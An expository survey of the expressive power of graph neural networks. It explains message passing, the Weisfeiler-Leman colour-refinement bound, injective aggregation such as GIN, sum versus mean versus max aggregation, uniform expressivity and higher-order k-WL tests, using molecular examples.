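# The expressive power of graph neural networks beyond the Weisfeiler-Leman colour-refinement test

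## Graphs, renumbering, message passing and colour refinement

A graph neural network is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of objects and the links between pairs of them. Molecules are the standard example, with atoms as the objects and chemical bonds as the links. Citation networks and social networks are also graphs. Typical tasks are to predict whether a molecule is toxic, or how relevant each paper in a citation network is to a given reader. The expressive power of a family of graph neural networks means which graphs it can tell apart and which functions it can represent. It does not depend on the training data.

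Most graph neural networks use message passing, in which each vertex carries a vector of numbers and repeatedly updates it from the vectors of the vertices linked to it. Colour refinement is a simple procedure from the 1960s for telling graphs apart. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, and a second group working independently proved that no message-passing network can separate two graphs that colour refinement fails to separate. Later designs get past this limit, for instance by working with pairs or triples of vertices at a time, and some can approximate every continuous function of a graph that does not depend on how its vertices are numbered.

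### Graphs and their matrices

A graph $G = (V, E)$ consists of a finite set $V$ of vertices and a set $E$ of edges, each an unordered pair of distinct vertices. Two vertices that share an edge are neighbours. The neighbours of $v$ form the set $N(v)$, whose size is the degree of $v$. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, works with such graphs and notes that the results extend to directed graphs and to graphs with edge labels, which can mark single and double bonds in molecules.

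Software usually stores a graph as two matrices. Once the vertices have numbers from 1 to $n$, the adjacency matrix $A$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if vertices $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row for each vertex, and that row holds whatever numbers describe the vertex, such as a code for the chemical element. Water has three vertices and two edges. If the oxygen atom gets number 1, and if a feature row reads (1, 0) for oxygen and (0, 1) for hydrogen, the matrices are

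$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1\\ 1&0&0\\ 1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&1\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the oxygen atom gets number 2 instead, they become

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\ 1&0&1\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\ 1&0\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The molecule is the same, but both matrices have changed. The new matrices are $A' = PAP^\top$ and $X' = PX$, where $P$ is the permutation matrix that swaps the first two positions. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $P$ on the left reorders the rows, and multiplying by its transpose $P^\top$ on the right reorders the columns to match.

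Two graphs $G$ and $H$ are isomorphic if they are the same up to such a renumbering. This means there is a one-to-one matching $\varphi$ between the vertices of $G$ and those of $H$ such that $u$ and $v$ are neighbours in $G$ exactly when $\varphi(u)$ and $\varphi(v)$ are neighbours in $H$, and matched vertices have equal features. Trying every matching is impractical for all but small graphs, since ten vertices already allow 3,628,800 of them. In 2016, László Babai found a much faster method that runs in quasipolynomial time, $2^{O(\log^c n)}$ for some constant $c$.

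### Why the numbering must not matter

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, trained networks on QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small organic molecules with 13 properties for each, computed by quantum-mechanical simulation. One property is the energy needed to break a molecule up into its atoms. The atoms are numbered arbitrarily in the file, and the energy does not depend on that numbering. A predictor that returned different energies for $(A, X)$ and $(PAP^\top, PX)$ would therefore be wrong on at least one of them.

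An ordinary neural network has exactly this defect. It takes a list of numbers in a fixed order and attaches a separate weight to each position, so the two descriptions of water above would in general produce two different answers. Training could in principle cure the fault if the data contained each molecule under many numberings, but Kostylev, in *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks*, points out that the extra effort is sometimes prohibitive, and that such a network also accepts inputs of one size only. The alternative is to build the symmetry into the network. A function $f$ that returns one answer for the whole graph is invariant if

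$$f(PAP^\top, PX) = f(A, X) \quad \text{for every permutation matrix } P.$$

Some tasks call for an answer at every vertex, for example a relevance score for every paper in a citation network. There the output is a matrix with one row per vertex, and its rows should move with the vertices. A function $F$ of this sort is equivariant if

$$F(PAP^\top, PX) = P\,F(A, X) \quad \text{for every permutation matrix } P.$$

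The number of edges is an invariant function. The list of all degrees is equivariant, since renumbering the vertices only reorders the list. The degree of vertex 1 is neither, since for water it is 2 if vertex 1 is the oxygen atom and 1 if it is a hydrogen atom.

By definition, an invariant function takes equal values on isomorphic graphs, but it may also take equal values on some non-isomorphic graphs, as the number of edges often does. An invariant function that took a different value on each isomorphism class would solve the graph isomorphism problem. Xu and colleagues give this as their reason for measuring networks against a weaker standard.

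### Message passing

A vertex's neighbours have no particular order, but their number matters, and several may have identical features. Their features therefore form a multiset, a collection in which order is irrelevant but repetition counts. Double braces denote multisets, so $\{\{a, a, b\}\}$ equals $\{\{a, b, a\}\}$ but differs from $\{\{a, b\}\}$.

The name "message passing neural network" comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who noticed that at least eight published models followed one pattern. Every vertex $v$ has a state $h_v$, a vector of numbers, which starts out as its row of features: $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$. In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ the network computes

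$$m_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{AGG}^{(t)}\big(\{\{\, h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v) \,\}\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}^{(t)}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, m_v^{(t)}\big),$$

and after the last round it produces one output for the whole graph:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{READ}\big(\{\{\, h_v^{(T)} : v \in V \,\}\}\big).$$

The aggregation function AGG condenses the neighbours' states into a single vector $m_v$, the message. The update function UPD combines the message with the vertex's own previous state. The readout function READ condenses the final states of all vertices into the prediction $\hat{y}$; tasks with an answer at every vertex do without it and use the final states themselves. AGG and READ are typically sums, averages or maxima, often with small neural networks applied before or after. A simple and common choice for one whole round is

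$$h_v^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_v^{(t-1)} + W_2 \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)} + b\Big),$$

where training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $b$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero.

All vertices share the same three functions, so one network can run on graphs of any size. Sharing them also makes each round equivariant. Renumbering the vertices changes neither a vertex's own state nor the multiset of its neighbours' states, so each vertex computes the same state as before and only the order of the states changes. A readout that ignores order then makes the whole network invariant. The network is also local, because after $T$ rounds the state of a vertex depends only on vertices at most $T$ steps away. Information from further away can reach the prediction only through the readout.

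### Colour refinement

Colour refinement sorts the vertices of a graph into classes, for which the customary name is colours. It runs as follows.

1. Give every vertex a starting colour that records its features. If there are no features, all vertices start with the same colour.
2. For every vertex, write down a pair: its current colour, and the multiset of its neighbours' current colours.
3. Give two vertices the same new colour exactly when their pairs are equal.
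4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round splits no class.

In symbols, the colour of $v$ after round $t+1$ is

$$c^{(t+1)}(v) = \big(c^{(t)}(v),\ \{\{\, c^{(t)}(u) : u \in N(v) \,\}\}\big).$$

Because the old colour is part of the pair, classes can split but never merge. Every round before the last adds at least one class, and $n$ vertices cannot form more than $n$ classes, so the colouring is stable after at most $n - 1$ rounds. Some graphs need all $n - 1$, according to *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the procedure's uses. Even so, a good implementation runs in time proportional to $(n + m)\log n$ for a graph with $m$ edges.

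To compare two graphs, one runs the procedure on both at once, giving equal pairs the same colour in both graphs, and counts the vertices of each colour in each graph after every round. If the counts ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, proves this by induction. An isomorphism matches vertices with equal starting colours and also matches their neighbours, so if matched vertices have equal colours after one round, they have equal colours after the next. If the counts still agree once both colourings are stable, the graphs may or may not be isomorphic.

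The path and the star on four vertices, for example, are the carbon skeletons of butane and isobutane, two gases with the same formula, C₄H₁₀, but different boiling points. In butane the four carbon atoms form a chain, while in isobutane one central carbon atom is bonded to the other three. Each skeleton has four vertices and three edges, and all vertices start white.

| | Path (butane) | Star (isobutane) |
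|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 white | 4 white |
| Vertices with one white neighbour: red | 2 (the ends) | 3 (the tips) |
| Vertices with two white neighbours: blue | 2 (the middle) | 0 |
| Vertices with three white neighbours: green | 0 | 1 (the centre) |

After one round the path has two red and two blue vertices, and the star has three red and one green. The counts differ, so the graphs are not isomorphic. Another round does not split any colour class, because in the path both ends have one blue neighbour and both middle vertices have one red and one blue neighbour, while in the star all three tips have one green neighbour.

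When all vertices start with the same colour, the first round only sorts them by degree, and the method's strength comes from the later rounds. The carbon skeletons of 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane both have one vertex of degree 3, two of degree 2 and three of degree 1, so their colour counts agree after one round. The second round separates them, because the degree-3 vertex has two neighbours of degree 1 in 2-methylpentane but only one in 3-methylpentane. Schwarzentruber cites a 1990 theorem of Neil Immerman and Eric Lander that colour refinement separates any two non-isomorphic trees (connected graphs without cycles). Colour refinement also succeeds on almost all graphs, in the sense that the probability that it separates a random $n$-vertex graph from every graph not isomorphic to it tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

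The Soviet mathematicians Boris Weisfeiler and Andrey Leman described the procedure at the start of a 1968 article on reducing graphs to a canonical form (Marciuš, 2024, *Weisfeiler-Lemanov algoritam*). The same article introduced a stronger version that colours pairs of vertices. H. L. Morgan had published a similar method in 1965 for indexing molecules at the Chemical Abstracts Service. It also updated each atom from its neighbours, but it ignored atom types and only added up numbers. Machine-learning papers usually call colour refinement 1-WL and often spell Leman's name "Lehman". Morris and colleagues note that 1-WL in the strict sense also counts the colours of non-neighbours, which makes no difference when comparing whole graphs.

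### What it means to distinguish two graphs

A test distinguishes two graphs if its outputs on them differ. Colour refinement distinguishes butane from isobutane because the colour counts differ. For neural networks the word needs more care, since "a graph neural network" can mean either one trained network with all its weights fixed or an entire architecture, whose weights are still open. An architecture is a family of functions $f_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of the parameters. It distinguishes $G$ and $H$ if

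$$f_\theta(G) \neq f_\theta(H) \quad \text{for at least one } \theta.$$

A tiny architecture is enough to show how little this promises. Take graphs without features, let every state start at 1, run one round with summation, and add up the results. The sum over a vertex's neighbours is then just its degree, and with one weight $w$ and one offset $b$ the output is

$$f_{w,b}(G) = \sum_{v \in V} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w \cdot \deg(v) + b\big).$$

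The degrees are 1, 2, 2, 1 in the path and 3, 1, 1, 1 in the star. With $w = 1$ the outputs are:

| $b$ | Path | Star |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 |

For this weight the outputs differ only when $b$ lies strictly between −3 and −1. The architecture still distinguishes the two graphs, because this requires only one setting of $w$ and $b$ that separates them. But training that starts from $w = 1$ and $b = -4$ will never find such a setting. At that starting point ReLU returns 0 at every vertex of both graphs, and small changes to $w$ or $b$ leave the outputs at 0. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves parameters in the direction in which a small change reduces the error, so here it leaves $w$ and $b$ unchanged.

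If the network averages over neighbours instead of summing, no choice of parameters can distinguish the path from the star. Every state starts at 1, and the average of any number of ones is 1, so every vertex in both graphs computes the same state in every round. Xu and colleagues observe that an average retains only the proportions of the elements in a multiset, not their number.

The definition is weak in other respects too. As Kostylev stresses, it allows different parameters for each pair of graphs. A single network has a fixed number of rounds, while colour refinement may need more rounds on larger graphs, so a single network may not match it on every graph. The two outputs may also differ by only a millionth, which rounding or noise could erase. And a network can give butane and isobutane different numbers without predicting either boiling point correctly.

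*Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) treats the functions an architecture can represent separately from how well a trained network performs on new graphs. There is much less theory about training itself. *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning*, a 2024 position paper, criticises the few existing analyses of gradient descent on graph networks for relying on strong assumptions, such as having no non-linear function between rounds. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) proves a convergence result for such linear networks and describes the role of expressive power in training as "poorly understood".

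## Two triangles and a hexagon: the limit of message passing

Let $G$ be two separate triangles and $H$ a hexagon, that is, a cycle on six vertices. Both graphs have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours. They are not isomorphic, because $H$ is connected and $G$ is not. A simplified form of the Cai-Fürer-Immerman (CFI) construction yields this pair when applied to a triangle. Suitable larger starting graphs yield pairs that much stronger tests cannot distinguish.

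Colour refinement cannot tell $G$ and $H$ apart. Without features, all twelve vertices start white. In the first round every vertex has the same pair, (white, {{white, white}}), so all twelve get the same new colour. This splits no colour class, so the procedure stops with six vertices of that colour in each graph.

A message-passing network does no better. All states start out equal to some vector $h$, and one round of the simple summing network turns every one of them into

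$$\sigma\big(W_1 h + 2W_2 h + b\big).$$

The states are still equal, so the next round also changes them all in the same way. After the last round, the readout receives six copies of the same vector from each graph, so it returns the same prediction for both.

This happens because messages carry no record of the vertex they came from. Three steps around a triangle lead back to the starting vertex, while three steps around the hexagon lead to the opposite corner, but the state that arrives is the same. Jegelka describes what a vertex can gather in $t$ rounds as a computation tree. The vertex is the root, its neighbours are the root's children, their neighbours are the grandchildren, and so on for $t$ levels, with a vertex repeated each time a walk returns to it. Every vertex of $G$ and $H$ has the same tree, in which each node above the last level has two children.

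### The upper bound and its proof

The same limit holds for every pair of graphs that colour refinement cannot distinguish. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, independently of Xu and colleagues. Both proofs use induction on the rounds.

Suppose that colour refinement fails on $G$ and $H$, so that after every round each colour occurs equally often in both. Take any message-passing network whose starting states are the same features that determine the starting colours. The proof rests on one claim. For every round $t$ and any two vertices $u$ and $v$, whether in the same graph or in different ones,

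$$c^{(t)}(u) = c^{(t)}(v) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_u^{(t)} = h_v^{(t)}.$$

At $t = 0$ this is true because equal starting colours mean equal features. Now assume it for round $t$, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after round $t+1$. That colour is a pair, so $u$ and $v$ had equal colours after round $t$, and their neighbours' colours formed equal multisets. By assumption, equal colours mean equal states, so $h_u^{(t)} = h_v^{(t)}$ and the neighbours' states also form equal multisets. AGG and UPD are the same functions at every vertex, and their inputs are the same for $u$ and $v$, so $u$ and $v$ have the same state after round $t+1$.

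A vertex's state is therefore a function of its colour, and the function is the same in both graphs. Since both graphs have the same number of vertices of each colour, they have the same multiset of final states, and READ returns the same value for $G$ and $H$.

The proof assumes only that all vertices share the three functions and that the order of the neighbours does not affect them. Widening the network makes each state a longer vector, but that vector is still a function of the colour. Additional rounds do not help once the colouring is stable, and on the triangles and the hexagon it is stable from the start. Training does not help either, because the theorem covers every choice of weights.

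The bound also covers some popular designs that do not quite fit the scheme. Graph attention networks weight each neighbour by a function of the two states involved, and graph convolutional networks divide by the square roots of the two degrees. Sato (2020) points out in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* that such quantities can count as part of the message. According to Jegelka, a network that divides by degrees can be one round ahead of colour refinement, but it ends up distinguishing no more than colour refinement does. To exceed the bound, a network needs information that colour refinement does not have, such as a different identifier at each vertex.

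### Injective aggregation reaches the limit

Not every message-passing network reaches the bound. One that averages over neighbours cannot even separate the path from the star. Xu and colleagues showed that a network reaches the bound if it runs for enough rounds and AGG, UPD and READ are all injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The proof reverses the earlier induction. Suppose that vertices with different colours have different states after round $t$. If two vertices have different colours after round $t+1$, then after round $t$ they differed in their own colour or in the multiset of their neighbours' colours. They therefore also differed in their own state or in the multiset of their neighbours' states, and injective functions preserve that difference.

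We still need an injective AGG that a neural network can compute. Adding up numbers is not injective, since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, so Xu and colleagues encode the elements before summing them. They number the possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, choose an $N$ larger than the size of any multiset that can occur, and replace element number $z$ by $N^{-z}$. The $z$-th digit after the point of the sum in base $N$ is then the number of times element $z$ occurs. With $N = 10$, element $a$ becomes 0.1 and $b$ becomes 0.01, so $\{\{a,a,b\}\}$ has the sum 0.21, which no other multiset of fewer than ten elements shares.

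The construction assumes that the features come from a countable set, such as the chemical elements or the whole numbers, and that the number of neighbours is bounded. Jegelka reports that for features that vary continuously, the codes must be vectors with at least as many entries as the largest degree in the graph if the functions involved are to be continuous.

The architecture that Xu and colleagues built on this result is the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN. Its update is

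$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\Big),$$

where MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network with several layers of weights. The number $\epsilon$ keeps a vertex's own state apart from those of its neighbours. If $\epsilon$ were 0, a vertex in state $a$ with a single neighbour in state $b$ would give the same sum, 0.11, as a vertex in state $b$ with a single neighbour in state $a$. With $\epsilon = \sqrt 2$ the sums are about 0.251 and 0.124. Any irrational $\epsilon$ works. All the codes are rational, so if two vertices with different states of their own had equal totals, $\epsilon$ times a non-zero rational number would have to be rational, which is impossible.

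The perceptron produces the codes for the next round. Perceptrons with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so suitable weights exist. A single layer without an offset is too weak. For example, it can't distinguish $\{\{1,1,1,1,1\}\}$ from $\{\{2,3\}\}$, because on positive numbers $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ is either always zero or proportional to $x$, so both multisets give the same total for every $w$. For predictions about whole graphs, GIN adds up the node states after each round and joins the sums from all rounds into one vector.

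Morris and colleagues reached the limit by another route, using the simple one-layer update with an offset. They keep the vectors for different colours linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Summing over the neighbours then preserves the count of every colour. For a graph with $n$ vertices, the next step combines these counts as the digits of a single number in base $n$, so that vertices with different neighbourhoods get different numbers. Comparing each number with a series of thresholds, one in each gap between the numbers that occur, gives a row of 1s and −1s. The rows for different neighbourhoods are again linearly independent, so the construction can be repeated in the next round, and the states never need more than $2n$ entries. But the thresholds depend on which numbers occur, so the weights are specific to the graph.

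### Sum, mean and maximum

Many networks use an average or a maximum instead of the sum. Let $a$ be the vector (1, 0) and $b$ the vector (0, 1), and take the maximum separately in each position.

| Neighbours' states | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {{a, b}} | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| {{a, a, b, b}} | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| {{a, a, b}} | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 1) |

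The sum separates all three multisets. The mean is the same for the first two, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged. The maximum is the same for all three, because it depends only on which elements are present. Changing the codes for $a$ and $b$ would not help, since the mean of the first two multisets is $\tfrac12(f(a) + f(b))$ for every code $f$.

The proportions of the elements in a multiset determine which elements it contains, so the mean retains at least as much as the maximum. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) gives the same ranking in terms of logic. Networks that sum can express conditions of the form "at least $k$ neighbours have this property", networks that average can express "at least this fraction of the neighbours have it", and networks that take maxima can express only "some neighbour has it". Each logic is strictly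 stronger than the next, provided that a different network may be used for each graph size.

Xu and colleagues tested the ranking on nine collections of graphs. In two of them, each graph represents a Reddit discussion thread. The vertices are users, with an edge between two users if one replied to the other, and the task is to name the community the thread came from. All vertices had the same feature. Networks that average over neighbours were right 50.0% of the time with two communities and 20.0% with five, no better than guessing. GIN with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0 reached 92.4% and 57.5%. Supplying each vertex's degree as a feature raised the averaging networks to 71.2% and 41.3%.

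On the other collections the choice of aggregation made less difference. For PTC, a set of 344 chemical compounds labelled by whether they cause cancer in rats, the averaging network scored slightly higher, at 66.6% against 64.6%, although the standard deviations were about 7 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that averaging loses little when features are varied and seldom repeat, because the multisets it confuses are then rare. Fixing $\epsilon$ at 0 did no harm in practice, although some contrived graphs require another value. Consistent with the upper bound, no network fitted its training data better than the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel, an older method that classifies graphs directly by their colour counts.

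### What message passing cannot compute

If colour refinement does not separate two graphs, no message-passing network can compute a function that takes different values on them. The two triangles and the hexagon are such a pair. The first graph contains two triangles and the second none, so no message-passing network can count triangles, or even detect one. Because the network must give the same answer for both graphs, its triangle count is wrong by at least 1 on one of them. It also cannot compute the number of connected components, as *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) notes for graphs without features. The same is true of the length of the shortest cycle, which is 3 in the first graph and 6 in the second, and the total number of cycles, which is 2 in the first and 1 in the second.

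The example extends to larger cliques, which are sets of vertices that are all joined to one another. The first graph consists of two separate cliques of $k$ vertices. The second has two rows of $k$ vertices, with each vertex joined to every vertex in the other row except the one opposite. For $k = 3$, the second graph is the hexagon. Every vertex in both graphs has $k-1$ neighbours, but the second graph has no edges within a row, so it contains no clique of three or more vertices.

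These failures also affect predictions for single vertices. Morris and colleagues give the example of a single graph made up of a triangle and a separate cycle of four vertices. All seven vertices keep the same colour, so a network cannot mark those in the triangle. Some patterns cause no difficulty, such as a vertex with two of its neighbours. The number of these depends only on the degrees, and it is 6 in both the two triangles and the hexagon. Which patterns a network can count later became a general standard for comparing architectures.

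All the pairs so far are regular, meaning that every vertex in both graphs has the same degree. Without vertex features, colour refinement fails to distinguish any two regular graphs of equal size and degree. Sato gives the chemical example of decaprismane and dodecahedrane, which both have the formula C₂₀H₂₀. The carbon atoms of the first form a prism with ten-sided ends, and those of the second form a dodecahedron. In both, each carbon atom is bonded to three others and to one hydrogen atom, so the hydrogen atoms add no information. The greatest distance between two carbon atoms is six bonds in the prism and five in the dodecahedron, so message passing cannot compute this maximum distance even in connected graphs.

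Regularity is not necessary for failure, as Sato shows with decalin and bicyclopentyl, both C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin consists of two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond. Bicyclopentyl consists of two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Each skeleton has 10 carbon atoms and 11 bonds. After the first round of colour refinement, both have two atoms of degree 3 and eight of degree 2. The second round splits the eight, and the colouring is then stable:

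| Carbon atoms | Neighbours | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1 junction, 2 near | 2 | 2 |
| Near | 1 junction, 1 far | 4 | 4 |
| Far | 1 near, 1 far | 4 | 4 |

Including the hydrogen atoms doesn't help distinguish the two molecules, because in both of them each junction carbon has one hydrogen and every other carbon has two. If the two compounds differ in some property, every message-passing network that receives only atoms and bonds will predict that property incorrectly for at least one of them. How often such pairs occur in ordinary datasets has to be measured.

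A very simple feature distinguishes the two molecules. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) describes a classifier that uses histograms of a few hand-picked quantities, one of which measures how many shortest paths run through each bond. In bicyclopentyl, the bond between the rings is a bridge, meaning that removing it would cut the skeleton in two, so the shortest paths for all 25 pairs of atoms in different rings run through it. Decalin has no bridge, so the histograms differ.

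### One network for each size, or one for all sizes

For each graph size $n$, the theorem on injective networks provides a message-passing network as powerful as colour refinement on graphs of that size. The network may depend on $n$ because the number $N$ in the coding scheme must exceed the number of neighbours, and there must be enough rounds for the colouring to become stable. Both requirements can grow with the graph. The theorem is often shortened to "message-passing networks are as powerful as colour refinement", which omits this dependence on size.

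Rosenbluth (2025) calls this non-uniform expressivity in *On The Uniform Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*. An architecture expresses a function uniformly if one network, with one set of weights, approximates it on graphs of every size. Rosenbluth compares a uniform network to an algorithm and a non-uniform one to a lookup table for the finitely many graphs of a given size. This matters in practice because networks are often trained on small graphs and then applied to larger ones. In Rosenbluth's experiments, networks for functions that are only non-uniformly expressible failed badly on graphs larger than those in training.

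Rosenbluth proves that the ranking of sum, mean and maximum no longer holds under uniform expressivity, because summing networks cannot express everything that averaging or maximum networks can. They cannot express the mean because it requires dividing a sum by a count, and a fixed ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, which cannot approximate division when the counts have no upper limit.

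Networks and logical formulas can also separate the same pairs of graphs yet differ in the properties that one network or one formula can express. Colour refinement separates exactly the same pairs of graphs as C², the logic whose formulas use only two variables but may count, as in "at least five vertices such that". *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2026) settled a question open since 2020 by showing that networks with a global readout in every round can express properties that first-order logic defines but no single C² formula does. One such property is that the edges of a directed graph arrange its vertices in a line from first to last. A three-round network can verify this by checking that every two vertices are joined by an edge and that no two have the same number of incoming edges. A C² formula counts only up to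 some fixed number, so on a long enough line it cannot distinguish the middle vertices.

Even for a fixed size $n$, the early proofs did not show that a network of reasonable size would be enough. Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test*, compared them with a construction of their own:

| Construction | Length of a message | Parameters in the update function | Same weights for every graph of size $n$ | Random weights |
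|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | proportional to $n$ | at least exponential in $n$ | yes | no |
| Morris and colleagues | proportional to $n$ | polynomial in $n$ | no | no |
| Aamand and colleagues | proportional to $\log n$ bits | polynomial in $\log n$ | yes | yes |

The improvement comes from random hashing. In a first version, each colour is a vector with a single 1 among $F$ positions, where $F$ is a prime number larger than $2n$. Summing these vectors over a node's neighbours gives the number of neighbours of each colour. The network multiplies this list of counts by a vector of random integers, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after division by $F$. Two different lists leave the same remainder with probability at most about $1/F$, so the remainder can serve as the new colour. The final version replaces the long vectors with strings of pseudo-random bits whose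 length is proportional to $\log n$. The sums of two different multisets of strings agree in any one position with probability at most 2/3, so the probability that they agree in every position is tiny.

All vertices use the same random weights, so the network remains invariant, though it can still fail with a small probability. Aamand and colleagues also proved that messages cannot be substantially shorter. Their example is a graph of separate stars of many different sizes. Every vertex must determine the size of its star within two rounds, and encoding a size of up to about $\sqrt n$ takes a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. They did not train any networks, but they simulated the scheme on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 scientific papers, and messages of length 35 reproduced colour refinement exactly in all 30 runs.

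The network in this construction still grows with the graph, though slowly. Rosenbluth and Grohe (2025), in *Repetition Makes Perfect*, removed this dependence on size by using recurrent networks, which repeat the same layer as many times as the input requires. Their result covers every computable function that assigns a value to each vertex and depends only on the size of the graph and the vertex's colours in colour refinement. For each such function, they prove that a single recurrent network with sum aggregation, ReLU and finite-precision weights computes it exactly on graphs of all sizes. An earlier recurrent construction, from 2024, needed a weight with infinitely many digits, which no computer can store.

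The proof turns the function into a network in stages. A vertex's colour can be exponentially long when written out in full, but it has a compact form of polynomial size. The vertices can build this form by passing messages, and an algorithm can compute the function's value from it. The next stage replaces the multisets of messages with sums, spacing the parts of each message far enough apart that they stay separate when several messages are added. Finally, a small ReLU network, applied repeatedly, simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The number format that earlier work used for such simulations breaks down when numbers are added, so the network converts every message to another format and back. Vertices may also finish a stage at different times, so a separate part of the network synchronises them.

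The theorem requires each vertex to receive the size of the graph as part of its input, and Rosenbluth and Grohe show that the full result is impossible without it. For functions of a whole graph, the result holds only if the graph is connected, since separate components cannot exchange messages. Adding a sum over all vertices to every round removes both restrictions. The weights have finite precision, but the states may need more and more digits as the graph grows. The overhead is polynomial but large. For features of $k$ bits, Rosenbluth and Grohe mention a bound of order $n^{10}k^2$.

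## The rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph: tests on pairs and triples of vertices

Colour refinement confuses the two triangles with the hexagon because a vertex's colour does not record whether its neighbours are joined to each other. The stronger test from Weisfeiler and Leman's 1968 article avoids this by colouring ordered pairs of vertices. Döring and Neuen (2026), in *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds*, define this test as follows. A pair $(v, w)$ starts with colour 2 if $v = w$, colour 1 if $v$ and $w$ are neighbours, and colour 0 otherwise. Each round then computes

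$$\chi_{i+1}(v,w) = \{\{\, (\chi_i(v,x),\ \chi_i(x,w)) : x \in V \,\}\}.$$

For every vertex $x$ of the graph, the rule records the colours of the pairs $(v, x)$ and $(x, w)$ together. If $v$ and $w$ are neighbours in a triangle, exactly one $x$ gives the colours (1, 1), namely the third corner. If they are neighbours in the hexagon, no $x$ does, because they have no common neighbour. The colour counts therefore differ after one round, and the test distinguishes the two graphs.

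### Two update rules and two numberings

The idea extends from pairs to tuples $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_k)$ of $k$ vertices. The starting colour of a tuple records which of its entries are equal, which are neighbours, and what features they have. Write $\mathbf{v}[i \leftarrow x]$ for the tuple with its $i$-th entry replaced by $x$. Two different update rules are in use, both for $k \ge 2$. Machine-learning papers mostly mean the following rule by $k$-WL:

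$$c^{(t+1)}(\mathbf{v}) = \Big(c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}),\ \{\{\, c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}[1\leftarrow x]) : x \in V \,\}\},\ \dots,\ \{\{\, c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}[k\leftarrow x]) : x \in V \,\}\}\Big).$$

The "folklore" version, $k$-FWL, is

$$c^{(t+1)}(\mathbf{v}) = \Big(c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}),\ \{\{\, \big(c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}[1\leftarrow x]),\ \dots,\ c^{(t)}(\mathbf{v}[k\leftarrow x])\big) : x \in V \,\}\}\Big).$$

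The first rule collects $k$ separate multisets, one for each position. The second puts each vertex $x$ into each of the $k$ positions in turn and records the $k$ resulting colours together as a tuple. For $k = 2$, the second rule is the classical test on pairs.

2-WL loses information by not keeping the colours together. For two neighbours $v$ and $w$ in the hexagon, the colour of the pair $(v, w)$ records that each has two neighbours, but not whether they have a neighbour in common. The pair therefore gets the same colour as a pair of neighbours in a triangle. In general, 2-WL distinguishes exactly the same graphs as colour refinement, despite storing $n^2$ colours instead of $n$. For $k = 1$, neither formula is useful, because replacing the only entry of a tuple discards all information about the edges. By convention, both 1-WL and 1-FWL therefore mean colour refinement.

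For $k \ge 2$, $k$-FWL is exactly as powerful as $(k+1)$-WL. For $k = 2$, it is easy to see that 3-WL is at least as powerful as 2-FWL. A triple $(v, w, x)$ in 3-WL can carry the colours of all three pairs inside it. When 3-WL runs through all choices of the third entry $x$, which plays the role of the detour vertex, it collects the same information that 2-FWL collects for $(v, w)$. The converse is harder to see directly, but both tests have the same distinguishing power as the extension of C² to three variables.

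The same name can therefore refer to tests of different power:

| Name in most machine-learning papers | Folklore name | Common name in logic and graph theory | Variables in the counting logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-WL or 2-WL | 1-FWL | 1-WL | 2 |
| 3-WL | 2-FWL | 2-WL | 3 |
| 4-WL | 3-FWL | 3-WL | 4 |

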